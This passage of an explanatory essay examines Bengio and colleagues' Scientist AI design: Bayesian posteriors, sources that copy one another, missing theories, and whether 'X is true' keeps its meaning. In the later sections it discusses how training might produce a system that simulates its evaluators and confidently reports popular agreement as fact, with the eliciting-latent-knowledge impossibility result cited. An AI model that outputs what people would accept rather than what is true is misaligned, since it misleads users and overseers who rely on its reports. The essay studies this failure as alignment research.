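Whether the measurement overturns the consensus depends on how the model explains the agreement. The middle row is close to the bottom one because five independent guides would all agree only 17% of the time, whereas copies always agree. Agreement alone therefore raises the probability of copying from 50% to 85%. Even a model that started with only a 3% probability of copying would give X a probability below 50% after the measurement.

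Without the measurement, copying never makes X unlikely. A guide that is right more often than not is still evidence for its claim, no matter how many others repeat it. To reject X, the model needs other evidence about X or a reason to think people tend to be wrong about such claims.

A model could learn how reliable sources are from questions that measurement has settled. In the running example, sources are right 70% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A model that had learned these figures would give a unanimous answer from five sources only a 34% probability of being correct. This works only if the unsettled questions resemble the settled ones.

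### Why a perfect posterior can be wrong

The training target for Scientist AI's Predictor is the posterior, not the truth. If the records and the prior produce the posterior in the top row of the table, a Predictor that assigns 77.6% to a false claim matches its target exactly. Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because it depends only on the prior, the model class and the data, and they accept that it can be wrong.

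More records can bring the posterior closer to the one that unlimited records would give, but even that posterior may not settle a question. The argument that the Predictor will be accurate as well as honest needs five further premises, about its theories, its data, its explanations, its language and the questions people ask.

### A correct theory among the candidates

At least one causal model that the system can express must imply the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues defend this premise by allowing these models to be written in natural language, mathematics and code of any length, which can express every known scientific theory.

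If the premise holds, Bayesian updating comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose the correct theory takes L bits to describe and so has a prior of 2⁻ᴸ. For any records D,

−log₂ P₀(D) ≤ −log₂ P(D | correct theory) + L.

The left side is the total log loss of someone who predicts each record by Bayesian updating. It exceeds the loss of someone who knew the correct theory from the start by at most L bits. For a theory of 1,000 bits and a million records, the average excess is at most 0.001 bits per record. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under suitable conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the correct theory if the data can distinguish it from the others.

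Both results are about predicting the records, and most of Scientist AI's records are of what somebody said. If two theories disagree about X but predict the same statements and measurements, their relative odds never change.

The outlook is worse if every candidate theory is wrong. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that the posterior then concentrates on the theories whose predictions come closest to the data, even if they are wrong about the question of interest. Suppose 16 of 20 sources repeat a misconception X, and the model includes only theories in which sources err independently and are right 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds that X is true will be about 26,000 to 1. More data makes the mistake worse, since with 40 sources split the same way, the odds rise to about 680 million to 1.

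If we add the theory that X is a misconception that 80% of sources repeat, and give that theory a prior of 1%, X has about a 3% chance of being false after the same 20 sources. One measurement like the one above raises that to 40%, and a second, independent one raises it to 93%. Without the added theory, two measurements raise it to only 1.5%. A small prior on the right explanation therefore lets later evidence settle the question, although the prior doesn't settle it by itself.

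A theory that the system can express may still never come up in training. In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio considers this more serious than the other two kinds of error, which are including implausible theories and getting the probabilities slightly wrong. Sampling from the network doesn't reveal a missing theory, because the network almost never produces it. In the travel guide case, a Predictor missing the copying theory would output 77.6% instead of 10.4%.

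The essay proposes searching for candidate theories beyond the network's own samples. Published theories would be among the candidates, and they would start with higher priors because the system could cite them instead of spelling them out. This puts the correct theory at a disadvantage when every published one is wrong. If citing an existing theory takes 30 bits and stating the correct new one takes 500, the records have to supply 470 bits of evidence for the new theory before the two are equally probable.

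### Data that bear on the question

Bengio and colleagues also require the records to eventually reveal as much about the correct causal model as everything observable could. The records can meet this requirement without anyone observing every fact directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone identified it through a telescope in 1846.

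But passive observation often can't identify causes. Bengio acknowledges that several causal models can fit even unlimited observational data. If two newspapers always print the same claims, their articles may not show which one copies the other, which matters if only one checks its facts.

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, host Rob Wiblin raised the related worry that a system that can't run experiments will learn less than one that can. Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and that an agent built on top of it could choose experiments while a guardrail screened out harmful ones. The training data can also include the results of other people's actions. This answer is reasonable for chemistry but helps less with history or private motives. Bengio and colleagues class intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so the Predictor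 can only estimate their probabilities.

The essay also assumes that the data are "genuine and not consistently erroneous", which seems to exclude cases where all sources share a misconception. Contextualization largely solves this problem, because "Guide G said X" is a correct record even if X is false.

The assumption still matters for factual records, because the Predictor treats them as certain. Wiblin suggested that an early version could take its verified facts from claims that 99.9% of people would accept, and Bengio endorsed the general plan. A misconception that nearly everyone shares would pass that test, and no later evidence could correct it. Machine-checked proofs, program outputs and scientific observations, which Bengio listed elsewhere in the interview as sources of hard facts, are much safer. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors among them to make little difference,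 which is plausible for scattered errors but not for a mistake in the fact that someone asks about.

### Facts as explanations of what people say

Apart from one fact being able to account for many records, Bengio and colleagues give other reasons to expect facts to be central to the most probable theories. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a theory that includes those causes should predict their statements better than one that starts from the statements. Facts also constrain each other. If two people make contradictory claims, the records of what they said will both be correct, but the claims can't both be true.

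This can hold without helping to establish X. "The guide writers copied an old book" is also a fact about the world, and it explains their agreement equally well whether or not the wall is visible. If the old book's author was guessing, the guides provide no evidence either way, and the Predictor should return to its prior.

A false theory can also be a compact explanation of many statements. Krestnikov's small models, for example, usually showed no preference for correct solutions over errors that followed a single rule. Those models learned by predicting text, so the result doesn't directly test Scientist AI.

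Bengio expects Scientist AI to be less susceptible than current language models to biases that most people share, because its explanations must fit all the evidence, including measurements that contradict the popular view. He told 80,000 Hours that language models would repeat a falsehood if they saw it often enough. When Wiblin objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories, Bengio agreed and pointed instead to these shared biases, which current models reproduce.

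How well this works will depend on how many independent facts bear on the error. The misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon conflicts with optics, the width of the wall and the distance to the Moon. But there may be no independent facts to contradict a prejudice about which applicants make good employees if the performance ratings come from managers who share it.

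### Whether "X is true" keeps its meaning

On subjects without verified facts, nobody tells the Predictor whether "X is true" is correct, so the statement gets its meaning from how training uses it. It could come to mean "people would agree that X", which would turn the Predictor into a human simulator. In the example of the copied guides, the probability that people would agree that X might be 99%, while the probability of X itself is 10.4%.

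Bengio and colleagues expect the latent statement to keep its ordinary meaning because it uses the same words as people's claims. It also has to fit with paraphrases, translations, implications, contradictions and measurements. A deviant meaning would make the theory longer, so the theory would have to predict the data better to make up for the extra bits. Another reason is that the system has a separate statement for "most people believe X", and writers often contrast that with X itself, as in "most people believe this, but it is false". Such sentences would be contradictory if both statements had the same meaning.

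Verified facts also shift the posterior toward the truth. Suppose popular opinion matches the measurements on 980 of 1,000 settled questions. On the other 20, a Predictor that puts 99% on the popular answer loses 133 bits more in total than one that puts 99% on the measured answer. The same calculation favored the human simulator when the labels contained people's mistakes, but it favors the truth here because the records are measurements.

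But those 1,000 questions fit equally well with a mixed meaning, in which "true" means actually true wherever measurements or proofs exist and "people would agree" everywhere else. The extra rule takes more bits to describe, but it might save as many by helping to predict what people say. In the interview, Bengio described psychology, history and society as subjects with almost nothing but communication acts. He said that training couldn't work without any verified facts, because the system learns from them how to express a claim about the world. The system must then apply what it learned from proofs and programs to claims about people and politics.

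Friedl and colleagues prove that this kind of transfer can fail. In their example, developers train an AI weather reporter and can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but not about sunshine, so the training score can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. They show that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that simulates its evaluators. They say their results also apply to Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

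The theorem rules out certainty of success but allows a high probability of it. If Scientist AI's objective worked as specified, it would also penalize a simulator, because it is zero only when every answer matches the posterior, including answers about things nobody observed. But the objective does not determine what words mean. The prior behind the posterior must already connect them to the right facts. If "X is true" is a statement about agreement under that prior, the simulator is optimal.

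When an audience member asked which part of the program would be hardest, Bengio (2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) replied that the meaning of latent statements might drift. He said there are arguments against this, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking that the statements mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model. That should catch a bizarre meaning, but it might miss a drift towards popular agreement, because the ordinary model learned from the same people.

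### Whether the accuracy carries over to real questions

The last premise is that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. Bengio and colleagues expect this with enough computation because only the posterior minimizes the objective. They also expect averaging over several explanations to reduce the remaining error.

Critics object that exact Bayesian inference is intractable, and a Predictor that matches the posterior on "nearly all" queries can still fail on many. If it is wrongly confident on one query in 10,000 and people ask a million a day, it gives 100 wrongly confident answers a day. Shared errors could account for much of the gap between "nearly all" and all. If they affect 1% of questions, the Predictor could give the popular answer to all of them and still match the posterior on the other 99%.

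Bengio and colleagues reply that their guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Short of that limit, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. They accept that some overconfident answers will remain after any finite amount of training, and compare them to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach new conditions. Bengio also expects a model that learns causes to handle unfamiliar questions better, because the laws of nature stay the same when circumstances change.

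Wiblin asked whether habits learned from mathematics and the hard sciences would carry over to psychology or fail completely. Bengio answered that a failure would show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. A Predictor with too little information should fail this way, but one that had learned the mixed meaning would be confidently wrong, especially on questions where people are unanimous.

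### Trusting confident answers without recovering everything

Bengio argues that safety requires less than a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which he doesn't claim to have. His 2025 talk treats the Predictor as a classifier that outputs "true" when its probability is close to 1, "false" when it is close to 0 and "unknown" otherwise. The Predictor is trained on statements whose truth is certain. With enough data and computation, it should output "true" or "false" only when that answer follows from what it has been given. At worst, it outputs "unknown" for a statement it could have resolved. A user could then trust its "true" and "false" outputs without knowing which of the "unknown" statements it could have resolved.

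Most important questions have no certain answer, such as whether a new drug will harm a particular patient. Bengio therefore proposes asking about the probability instead. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 5%" is either true or false, because the prior and the data fix that probability even if nobody has calculated it. Suppose the Predictor's error is at most δ with probability at least 1 − β. Then, with at least that probability,

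l + δ < Q < h − δ implies l < Pₙ < h,

where Q is the Predictor's answer and Pₙ the posterior. If δ is 2 percentage points, an answer below 3% shows that the posterior is below 5%.

δ is hard to find. Developers can compare the Predictor with the exact posterior on small artificial problems, but nobody knows the posterior for an open-ended question about medicine or politics. Bengio wants the system to estimate its own reliability, but that estimate could also be wrong.

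Withheld knowledge mostly makes a guardrail less useful, because the guardrail blocks an action if the Predictor can't determine whether it is harmful. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes doing nothing is the cautious choice, and that situations where doing nothing is dangerous need a separate analysis. Withholding matters more if the aim is to correct human errors. A Predictor that answers "unknown" to every question about a popular misconception doesn't mislead people, but it leaves the misconception uncorrected.

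The promise about confident answers also depends on what the words mean. If "X is true" has come to mean "people would agree that X", the Predictor will be most confident about the misconceptions everyone shares. Asking about an interval doesn't help, because "the posterior probability of X is above 95%" could be correct about agreement while being badly wrong about the wall. A guardrail would have the same problem if "this action is harmless" meant that people would judge it harmless.

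Bengio and colleagues want doubt about meaning to count as doubt about the answer. If the two meanings are equally likely, the answer for the copied guides would be about 55%, halfway between 99% and 10.4%, and a cautious system would report "unknown". This protects users only as long as the Predictor treats both meanings as possible.

### Cost and timing

In his summary of the interview, Wiblin reports that critics doubt the design would be as technically sound in practice as in theory. They also argue that it could arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are improving fast and are expensive to match. Training an equally capable Predictor to monitor another system would roughly double the total computing needed for training. Bengio said a full-scale version would take billions of dollars, while LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments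 for much more.

Bengio replied that Scientist AI can use the same networks and most of the same training methods as current models, so it would benefit from other developers' improvements. He expects it to be more capable than those models because it has to reason in explicit steps. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to what they already do. Neither argument is strong evidence about how well the method would work.

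A cheaper option is to fine-tune an existing model on the new objective, but Bengio acknowledges that this loses the mathematical guarantees.

### Experiments that would test the premises

LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger models and measure whether deception declines as training continues. Bengio said that in early work, most of the open models his team tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after any fine-tuning, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new objective itself reduces a model's abilities.

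These experiments focus on honesty, and a model can become more honest without correcting any shared errors. Artificial worlds would test error correction more directly. Twenty yes-or-no latent variables have about a million combinations, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. Researchers could generate testimony from sources that copy one another, add a few measurements and compare the Predictor's answers with the exact posterior. Leaving copying out of the available theories would show how much a missing explanation worsens the answers. Testing on kinds of questions that were rare in training would show whether accuracy carries over to them.

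Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the system's proposed explanations to test whether facts dominate. Researchers could also remove a fact from those explanations and see whether predictions of what people say get worse. If the predictions don't get worse, the fact wasn't contributing to them.

The meaning of "X is true" is harder to test. One approach would use claims that nearly everyone believed until later evidence refuted them. Researchers would train one Predictor on text from before the correction and another on the same text plus the decisive measurements, recorded as facts. Both should give a high probability that people at the time would agree with the claim, but the second should give the claim itself a much lower probability. The test that Bengio and colleagues propose on subjects with few verified facts could reveal the mixed meaning only if the researchers knew the correct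 answers, so they could use only misconceptions that somebody has already discovered.
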